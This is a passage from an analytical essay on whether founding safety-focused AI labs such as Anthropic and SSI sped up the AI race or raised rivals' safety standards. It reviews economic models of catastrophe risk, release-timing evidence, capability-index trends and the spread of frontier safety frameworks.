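Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less dangerous when it comes, but only if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms then spend enough of the extra on safety. Whether the billions that investors gave Anthropic made AI safer or more dangerous could therefore depend on how many other labs there were.

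Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also offer the best theoretical support for adding a safety-focused lab. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. Adding a cautious developer can help for the same reason. But they have in mind a government-sponsored project, which does not need customers to fund its next model. A private lab would have to make its commitment convincing by other means, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

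### Gan's condition for accepting a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, expresses the harm from one more lab in months and probabilities. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, but reports checking all of its output.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent always goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

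In the model, the danger at any moment is a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. These rates add up over the whole period to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance. Delay leaves more time for safety research, and each extra year cuts the remaining danger to 36 per cent of what it would have been. But delay also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. If the extra time produced no useful safety research, slowing down would only increase the risk. Anyone who doubts that safety research will make steady progress therefore has reason to reject all the results below.

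The condition uses these symbols:

- N is the number of labs.
- V, the value of a month, is how much cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one more month.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
- Π is the commercial prize for the lab that ends up as market leader, and B is what each lab is worth without it.
- π = Π / (Π + NB) is the prize's share of what all the labs together stand to gain.
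- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by exp(κ).

Now suppose the labs are level and one of them considers a month's delay while the others carry on. Its own work carries only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by V/N. Against that, it loses r because its payoff comes later, and it also loses ground to its rivals. Its chance of the prize falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the Π/N + B that the lab can expect to receive gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay only if

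V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

which, multiplied by N, becomes

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A rule binding every lab would need only V ≥ r, because the industry as a whole bears all the hazard and some lab gets the prize in any case.

Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at three times B. With two labs, π is 3/5, so the right-hand side is 0.5 + 4.5, or 5.0 per cent a month. The table gives the other cases.

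| Labs | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hazard cut needed per month | Compute spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | – | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

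The common rule has to be drastic because compute keeps growing whatever the labs do. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the period by only about four months.

These percentages rest on assumed inputs and are not estimates of real danger. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Daniel Kokotajlo works. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would spend exactly half of their compute on capability research. The row for three labs therefore reflects that choice, and the rows for two and four show what changes when only the number of labs differs. Nobody has measured κ for real AI companies, and the results are sensitive to it. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would run a 49 per cent risk, close to the figure for two labs in the table.

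Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 per cent. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, a cut of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent, although they did not ask the researchers to assume a full-speed takeoff. At that level, no value of κ makes three labs spend half their compute on research, so the model would have to be set up differently.

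The prize and the shared danger also reinforce each other. With three labs in the main scenario, the risk would be 12 per cent if a head start earned nothing, and 33 per cent if each lab still wanted the prize but had to count all the hazard from its own work. The risk reaches 75 per cent when labs both compete for the prize and ignore most of the harm they might do to one another.

### Why the models disagree

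A new lab can draw on resources the industry already has or bring in new ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries with the same total resources, while Gan gives each added lab as much compute as the others already have. Dividing existing resources leaves less for safety, whereas new resources can speed up the field even if every lab keeps its safety budget unchanged. Anthropic did some of both, since it took experienced people from OpenAI but raised billions that OpenAI might never have received.

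The models also differ in how they measure danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's carelessness matters. In Gan's main version, the labs share out a fixed amount of hazard, so a fourth lab adds no danger until the others change their behaviour. In another version, each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. A lab is then willing to wait only if delay cuts the hazard by at least 7.5 per cent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three and 8.0 with four. A fourth lab makes the others slightly less hasty, because there are more rivals to share the prize with, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five. Anthropic's founding could therefore have made catastrophe more likely even if rivals did not hurry in response.

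The sharpest disagreement is about whether one lab's restraint spreads. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and by speeding up if the ratio is lower. When one lab holds back, each of the others becomes likelier to win. If the prize is most of what a lab hopes for, it now has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain by hurrying. If the prize is small beside what the lab already has, the easier chance of winning matters more. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, and the rivals do not react. With four it is 8, and they would speed up if they were not already at the limit of their compute. A careful lab's example is therefore most likely to spread in a small industry, but founding the lab makes the industry larger.

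If only one of the three labs drastically cut its research, to the level set by the common rule, the other two would lower theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the improvement if the rule bound all three.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose whether to release a product immediately or test it first. Competition may lead a firm to release too early to win market share, or to wait so that its rival bears the expense of discovering the dangers. Premature release is more likely when the two products are similar, because then they are probably either both safe or both unsafe, and a firm that waits risks losing customers to a rival whose product works. A spin-off that uses its parent's methods, as Anthropic did at first, fits that case better than a lab with a different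 technical idea. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which might not be true of a superintelligence.

### Secrecy and openness

The case for OpenAI's original plan to share its research is stronger in Gan's model than in the founders' emails. If every lab published its discoveries about capability immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research created. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule, even if no such rule existed. Gan admits that real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals. The model also omits a danger from the argument Sutskever summarised in 2016, that an unscrupulous developer could take the published methods and skip the safety work.

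Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without being forced to. Each can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm has moved ahead of it. Own progress raises a firm's profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If the monthly risk of disaster is constant once the leader passes that line, a level pair earns more by keeping pace with safety than by racing when that risk is above

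(1 − g) × (α − β)

which is the growth in profit they give up by holding back. If safety advances at half of full speed and racing would raise both firms' profits by 4 per cent a month, the figure is 2 per cent a month.

That alone does not make them hold back, because a firm gains more by racing while its rival waits than by racing alongside it. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, firms that respond to each other's current position always end up racing. When the danger is high, only restraint is stable. In between, both can last, so two identical pairs of firms might behave differently depending on what each firm expects of the other. In that middle range, distrust could lead firms to race even if it did not change what they stood to gain.

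In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for some time before release, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This suggests that secrecy like that of SSI, which publishes almost nothing, makes restraint harder, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* ignorance is safest. In that paper, by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions only once, so knowledge can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms that can react later may also use it to deter cheating. Secrecy is therefore more likely to help when nobody expects to control the race, and to do harm when the labs might agree to slow down. However, Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms and do not consider how a third would affect their restraint.

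### Testing the race on people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, to play a simple race online. They analysed 338 participants from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won a prize, but the winner could lose everything through a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or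 90 per cent.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that players would behave more safely at the 90 per cent maximum than at 60 per cent. They found no significant difference. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent version later.

The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When a player was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 85 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were a fifth to a quarter lower for each step of lead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the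 two full analyses, and then barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The title's "drives" is therefore too strong, and Fernández Domingos and Han themselves say these associations do not establish cause.

The experiment also differs from an AI race in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show what a third would have done. The result about copying an opponent's last move is more useful here because it suggests how one lab's carelessness might spread even among people who don't like taking risks.

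*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of competitors, but used language models as players. Each of seven models played the same game, with two to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models. Some models could state the rules but failed to keep track of the score, and some changed their moves when the researchers changed only the labels for the answers. The researchers call their findings exploratory, and the results are weak evidence about companies. No experiment has yet had people face a growing number of rivals.

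### What the models leave out about a safety-minded entrant

None of these models describes a lab like Anthropic or SSI at its founding, with private investors and founders who had left a rival and said they feared catastrophe more than commercial failure. Most assume that the labs are alike. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' cautious public developer comes closest, but a private lab that wants to be cautious also has to keep its investors.

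A rough calculation with the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how hard that could be. With µ = 1, e = 1 and nobody's capability known, three teams settle at a safety level of one third. Suppose one of them instead takes every precaution while the others stay where they are. It can win only if its capability exceeds both of theirs by more than two thirds, which happens about once in 81 races. To win more often, it would have to relax its standards or spend billions of dollars to become much more capable.

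The models also assume that a new lab takes no one from existing labs. If Anthropic's founders were more cautious than the colleagues they left, OpenAI lost some of its caution. But it also lost people who were very good at building larger models, which might have slowed it for a time. In all of these models, enmity stays the same when a new competitor appears, although Hassabis regarded OpenAI's founding as a betrayal.

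Anthropic's defenders could object that the formal models leave out the good an entrant's research might do for everyone. In Gan's model, a fourth lab raises the risk from 75 to 81 per cent. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive at every lab, the risk in the three-lab race would fall to 63 per cent at the old speed, but only to 66 per cent once the labs responded to the lower danger by going faster. Gan calculates the two effects separately and they cannot simply be added. Still, a lab whose methods helped the whole industry that much might do more good than harm, though the case would be weaker for a lab that was careful only with its own AI models.

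Labs in these models also care mainly about their own payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the losses to society, as the founders of safety-focused labs say they do. So the models may be too pessimistic about such founders, unless competition or investors lead them to behave like other labs.

Finally, comparing three labs with four assumes that only three would have existed without the entrant. If another company would otherwise have become the fourth lab, the choice was between a careful fourth lab and a less careful one. A model in which all labs are alike would show no difference between those two cases.

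## Evidence on whether rivals moved faster after each new lab appeared

Critics often say that a new lab worsens race dynamics. It could do so in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Channel | How it could speed up a rival | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival products | The rival releases sooner to keep customers or attention | Release plans that changed on news of a competitor |
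| Published research | The rival copies a method it would otherwise have had to discover | Later models built on the new lab's papers |
| Bidding for staff | Higher pay draws more people into the field, though a lab that loses staff may slow down | Offers, counteroffers and departures |
| Investor interest | One lab's success brings in money that buys compute for all of them | Funding that followed the success |
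| Proof that something is possible | The rival commits people and chips to an approach it had doubted | Projects started after a demonstration |

A lab that wants to release a model three months early is more likely to cut short safety tests and product work than training, because a model with less training might not beat a competitor's. The lab could also release a model it already has. Doing so creates no new capability, and it brings dangerous AI nearer only if it attracts customers and investors who then pay for larger models.

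Evidence that a new lab made a rival move faster is strong if documents from the time or named participants cite the new lab as the reason the rival changed its plans. It is moderate if several unnamed insiders do. Timing alone is weak evidence, because labs that release something every few weeks will often seem to be responding to each other.

### Google after OpenAI's founding

According to a 2023 article on the Barrington Hills Observer's site, the founders' disputes sped up AI development because each split created more competition. This is hard to confirm for OpenAI's founding in 2015. Google fought to keep Sutskever, but trying to keep a researcher doesn't show that it worked faster. AlphaGo, DeepMind's most famous project of the period, had already beaten a professional Go player two months before OpenAI launched.

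Published research had a clearer influence, and it went both ways. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it for the first GPT in June 2018. Four months later Google published BERT, a language model in two sizes, and made the smaller one the same size as GPT to compare them. Google was evidently watching OpenAI by then, although its researchers might have built much the same model anyway.

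OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in May 2020 how much a very large language model could do, and dates collected by Epoch AI suggest that other labs took note. DeepMind followed with the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia with a 530-billion-parameter model in January 2022, and Google with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM that April. All three were larger than GPT-3. But 18 months is a slow response from a company with as many chips as Google, and Epoch lists all three models as unreleased. OpenAI may have drawn its rivals towards larger models in these years, but it did not hurry them to market. The evidence that it influenced the size of their models is weak, because it rests mostly on the order of publication.

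### Claude held back, ChatGPT hurried out

Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT existed and did not release it. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, dates the training of this first Claude to early 2022. According to Perrigo, the training finished that summer, when Anthropic had about 50 staff. Amodei told him that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, but he did not think the choice was clear-cut. He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other even though both would be better off if neither did.

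Amodei gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said an early release could have pressed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

Anthropic did not start selling Claude until March 2023, but its motive for waiting is harder to check, because the explanation comes from Amodei and flatters his company. A start-up of 50 people might also have struggled to serve millions of users. Waiting probably looked like a smaller sacrifice in 2022 than it does now. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no interest, according to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024).

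Anthropic held Claude back, but rumours of it reached OpenAI. In February 2023 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that OpenAI's staff had been told in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot fast, partly because some executives feared that rivals would release one first. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI. According to three people they cited who were at the company then, staff were told to launch within weeks.

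In the fullest account, published later by Reuters, four people said OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Rumours of Anthropic's project then spurred Altman to tell staff to prepare whatever chatbot could be ready soonest. One person recalled the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Daily Sabah's copy of the report includes no denial. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, and John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had been working on a chat interface, did not respond.

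Other accounts explain the timing of ChatGPT's release without mentioning Anthropic. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled that colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished. According to Techyes, Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release, and he and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. *Forbes*, quoted by Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised tools. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion excited the public.

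These accounts are compatible. OpenAI could have gone back to the chatbot because its alternatives had failed and its leaders liked to release early, and still have set a two-week deadline because of Anthropic. In that case, OpenAI would have hurried somewhat even without Anthropic. The evidence that Anthropic contributed is moderate. Several insiders said so to different reporters over several years, but all were anonymous, and the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

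If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until March 2023 to release a chatbot, the rumour brought the release forward by at most 104 days, the time between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4's on 14 March 2023. By Perrigo's dates, Amodei had held Claude back for about three months before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic therefore delayed the first popular chatbot by perhaps three months compared with releasing Claude at once, but the chatbot may still have arrived up to three and a half months earlier than if Anthropic had not existed.

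The order to hurry did not produce a more capable model, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a series that Epoch AI dates to March 2022. The release had a larger effect through the money and attention it drew, which OpenAI did not foresee. Inside the company, ChatGPT was a "low key research preview", according to the Barrington Hills Observer, and most researchers were busy with more advanced technology.

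### Google's emergency response

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best documented of these episodes. In December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to respond. Pichai later said on a podcast that he had not issued a code red, though others at Google might have used the phrase, but he did not deny that the company was responding. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged its two main AI groups, and Pichai wrote that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

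That is strong evidence that rival products made labs move faster. Google had been running a conversational model, LaMDA, internally since 2021, so it already knew that one could be built. It learned from ChatGPT how much the public wanted one. Google was also responding to a product with millions of users, seven years after OpenAI's founding, and an equally popular chatbot from Meta would probably have alarmed it just as much.

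ChatGPT's success also made it much easier for any lab with a comparable model to raise money, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started. By the middle of 2024, according to Perrigo, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and employed about 500 people, ten times as many as when it held Claude back. Some investors would have backed Anthropic without ChatGPT, as Tallinn and Moskovitz had in 2021.

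### Claude 3 and the disputed promise

Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable system the public could use. Epoch AI counts its largest version, Claude 3 Opus, as the first model to overtake GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. In one edition of the index, Claude 3 Opus scores 126.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, but the uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the gap.

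Some people who worried about AI risk felt misled. They said Anthropic's leaders had given early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only second-best models. Others who had followed Anthropic since before its founding had never heard of such a promise. Much of the dispute concerns private conversations that outsiders cannot check. In a public statement in March 2023, Anthropic said it did not want to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and gave this as a reason for not publishing some of its research. Anthropic did not promise in that statement never to release the best model, though a reader could easily have taken it as a wider policy.

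Critics argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Claude 3 beat its competitors. If it did, the company had gone back on what it had let people believe, and if it didn't, the announcement was false advertising. But a model can be slightly better than a year-old rival without meaningfully advancing the frontier. That defence soon became harder to use, because Anthropic had announced that it would update Claude 3 frequently, and its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, led Epoch's index for 84 days from June 2024.

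OpenAI released an improved GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April, five weeks after Claude 3, and GPT-4o on 13 May. A lab cannot plan and train a large model in five weeks, so Claude 3 could have changed only when OpenAI released its models or how thoroughly it tested them. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests, but the newspaper attributed the rush to a Google conference in the same week.

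Claude 3 could also have revealed something about how Anthropic trained it. Outsiders had guessed at a training method from a product before, when OpenAI offered a version of GPT that could fill a gap in the middle of a text. Once they knew the feature existed, they could work out a plausible way to build it. A model that only predicts what comes next can learn to fill gaps if engineers move the middle passage of each training text to the end. But OpenAI had had a year since GPT-4 to improve its own methods, and Google had published results for Gemini Ultra before Claude 3 came out. Claude 3 therefore probably taught neither company much, and the evidence that its release sped up rivals is weak.

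### Reactions since late 2024

OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers onto such models around the end of that year, after seeing OpenAI's early success. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI responded by putting more resources into its competing product, Codex.

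There is moderate evidence that companies reacted in this case, but they were mainly changing direction. They took researchers and chips from other work, so total progress rises only if the new work is more productive than the old work or the company adds to its resources.

Between August 2025 and mid-June 2026, Anthropic released models within a week of an OpenAI release about as often as would be expected by chance, so these dates alone are not evidence of a race. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, the bet is that the other will soon follow. Fortune (2026) described Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out on 5 February 2026, as "dueling releases". But about 40 per cent of all days in the period fell within a week of one of ten OpenAI release dates taken from Epoch's table of models.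 If Anthropic's nine releases had been scattered at random, three or four would have fallen that close to an OpenAI release, and three did. The table may omit some products, and labs might avoid each other's dates as well as chase them.

The rivalry also affected how fast the companies tried to raise money. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic announced its confidential filing for a share sale on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready for a listing so soon, and reportedly told her to manage it or find bankers and lawyers who could. He said on television that he did not want to rush, and OpenAI later postponed the listing. Three people close to the disagreement described it to Reuters, so this is a fairly well-supported case of one company hurrying because of another. The hurry to raise money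 would have affected AI development only through the chips the money bought.

### A lab without a product

SSI had no products or published methods, so it could have sped up its rivals mainly by competing for people and money. It lost Gross to Meta in the 2025 bidding war for AI staff, but such a small company can have had little effect on pay across the industry. Its $32 billion valuation may have encouraged investors to fund other well-known researchers. Nobody has shown this, though, and several of those researchers' labs had similar backers and equally famous founders, so they might have raised the money anyway.

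SSI's secrecy should not hide its effect on rivals, because if Altman or Hassabis had changed a release date for fear of Sutskever, the evidence would be inside OpenAI or Google. Staff at both companies have often talked to reporters about Anthropic, but no comparable report about SSI has appeared. On present evidence, SSI has had no measurable effect on how fast other labs work. That would change if it released a model as good as the rumours of August 2026 suggested.

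### How often the lead changes

Data for the whole industry avoid the problem of anonymous witnesses, and at first they seem to show a race getting faster. Epoch AI looked at which model had the best score on its index at each moment after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 stayed on top for almost a year. Another 17 models then took the lead up to June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These were the six longest:

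| Model | Lab | Reached the top | Days there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes that the lead has changed hands 17 times and that competition has become much fiercer. But Epoch's count includes changes between models from the same lab. Three of the six leads in the table ended when one OpenAI model overtook another. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row with o1-mini and o1, longer than any single model has led since GPT-4. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs over a slightly longer period. Epoch also counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well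 within the margin of error.

Stays at the top could be short even without competition. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, or two points every seven weeks. A monopolist that released a new model after every two points of improvement would produce the same record. Stays became shorter partly because labs now release smaller improvements more often. They may do so because of competition, but we can't confirm that from the count.

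### Faster progress since April 2024

Top scores on the index have also been rising faster than they used to. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the top scores from December 2021 to December 2025, choosing the join date that gave the smallest errors. In the best fit, the top score rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch's statistics favour this bent line over a single straight one by nearly six to one, but Epoch did not compare it with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper.

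The date of the break is too uncertain to show which event, if any, caused it. Epoch's estimate falls five weeks after the release of Claude 3, but its 90 per cent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which also includes Google's merger of its AI groups, the launch of xAI and the founding of SSI. The interval begins two years after Anthropic was founded. If founding the company sped up progress at the frontier, it did so after a long delay, during which other causes could have emerged.

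Reasoning models are one of those causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend on four measures of ability. Progress had sped up on three of them, and separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The speed-up appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch attributes o1's gains over its predecessor to a new training method rather than to much more training compute. Reasoning models do not fit the dates perfectly either, since o1's first version appeared five months after the estimated start of the speed-up.

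We also can't assume that reasoning models developed independently of the rivalry. OpenAI might have developed them more slowly without competitors, but nobody has published evidence about this. Anthropic might have adopted them later if OpenAI had not shown that they worked, though the only evidence about that comes from Reuters' three unnamed sources.

Chinese developers were catching up in the same years. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. A trailing lab can still push the leader to move faster. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote publicly that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". No OpenAI leader is known to have said the same publicly about Anthropic, and DeepSeek was not founded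 to protest another lab's safety record.

Compute is the hardest cause to separate out, because it was growing about fivefold a year, according to Globaia. Comparing progress at equal levels of compute would remove Anthropic's effect if its rumoured chatbot hurried the release of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT then brought in the investors who paid for the chips. Without adjusting for compute, a researcher would attribute to Anthropic the progress made with chips that investors would have bought anyway. Better data on model scores would not solve this, because there are only three safety-focused labs to study and no comparable AI industry without them.

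## Evidence on whether safety-focused labs raised their rivals' standards

A new lab can change how carefully its rivals work as well as how fast, and Anthropic's founders counted on making rivals more careful. Their claim of a race to the top holds for a particular practice if one lab started it, rivals adopted it, and those rivals would not have done so anyway. Timing alone is weak evidence that the first lab influenced the others, so it also matters whether rivals named that lab as a reason and whether anyone else was pushing them to adopt the practice.

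### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

Frontier safety policies are the strongest case. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, promising to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model passed a set threshold, Anthropic would have to apply the stricter safeguards of a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required better protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined.

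Anthropic (2026) says it hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, which might then become industry standards or inform laws. It counts this as a success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and DeepMind eight. But each company also published close to an international summit on AI:

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Nearest summit |
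|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Bletchley Park, six weeks later |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Bletchley Park, about six weeks earlier |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul, four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, a week later |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, the same week |

Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including all five in the table, promised to set thresholds for severe risks, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish a framework by the Paris summit. Meta and xAI published theirs only when that deadline arrived, so the governments' request explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does.

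The companies also shared advisers. METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped Anthropic develop the idea and published its own case for such policies in the same month. It had already tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy, a paper led by DeepMind researchers proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. Its co-authors included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who had founded METR's parent organisation.

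The idea was already circulating at all three companies, so OpenAI and DeepMind would probably have published something similar without Anthropic. Anthropic may still have led them to do it sooner, and it showed that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business. The evidence that it influenced the other two is moderate at best, since it consists of the order of publication and Anthropic's own account.

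Anthropic may have had more influence through legislation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. Governments therefore partly spread what companies had written, and their laws can reach developers that would never have followed Anthropic's example. But GovAI credits the frameworks as a group, so this doesn't show the effect of Anthropic's policy alone either.

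### What rivals copied

Rivals copied the basic structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards. In its first framework, OpenAI said it would not release a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards, or continue developing one it rated above "high". Some companies also adopted classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous biology. Anthropic used them when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced comparable protections for its ChatGPT agent two months later. However, OpenAI already had a threshold for biological risk and said the new model might have reached it.

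Rival labs were less willing to copy arrangements that let someone else check or overrule the company. Anthropic has a named officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy and has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI development, reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. The reviewers found no internal or external audit of DeepMind's framework and no defined decision-maker in xAI's. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a framework by June 2026.

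### Interpretability and written principles

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, predates Anthropic. Chris Olah worked on it at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded the company. Anthropic has a better claim to a method its researchers used in October 2023, in which a second network breaks down a small language model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each represent one concept. By May 2024, Perrigo reports, they had found millions of features in a version of Claude and could change its behaviour by switching them on and off.

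OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 two weeks later, and DeepMind released features for its own Gemma models that July. OpenAI must have started its work before May, though it could have been responding to the October paper. But an independent group had published nearly the same method a month before Anthropic did, so the method would probably have spread anyway. It is also unclear whether the method raised anyone's standards. DeepMind's researchers cut back their work on it in 2025 after simpler techniques did better in practical tests. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute objected to relying on interpretability at all, because "detection is not prevention".

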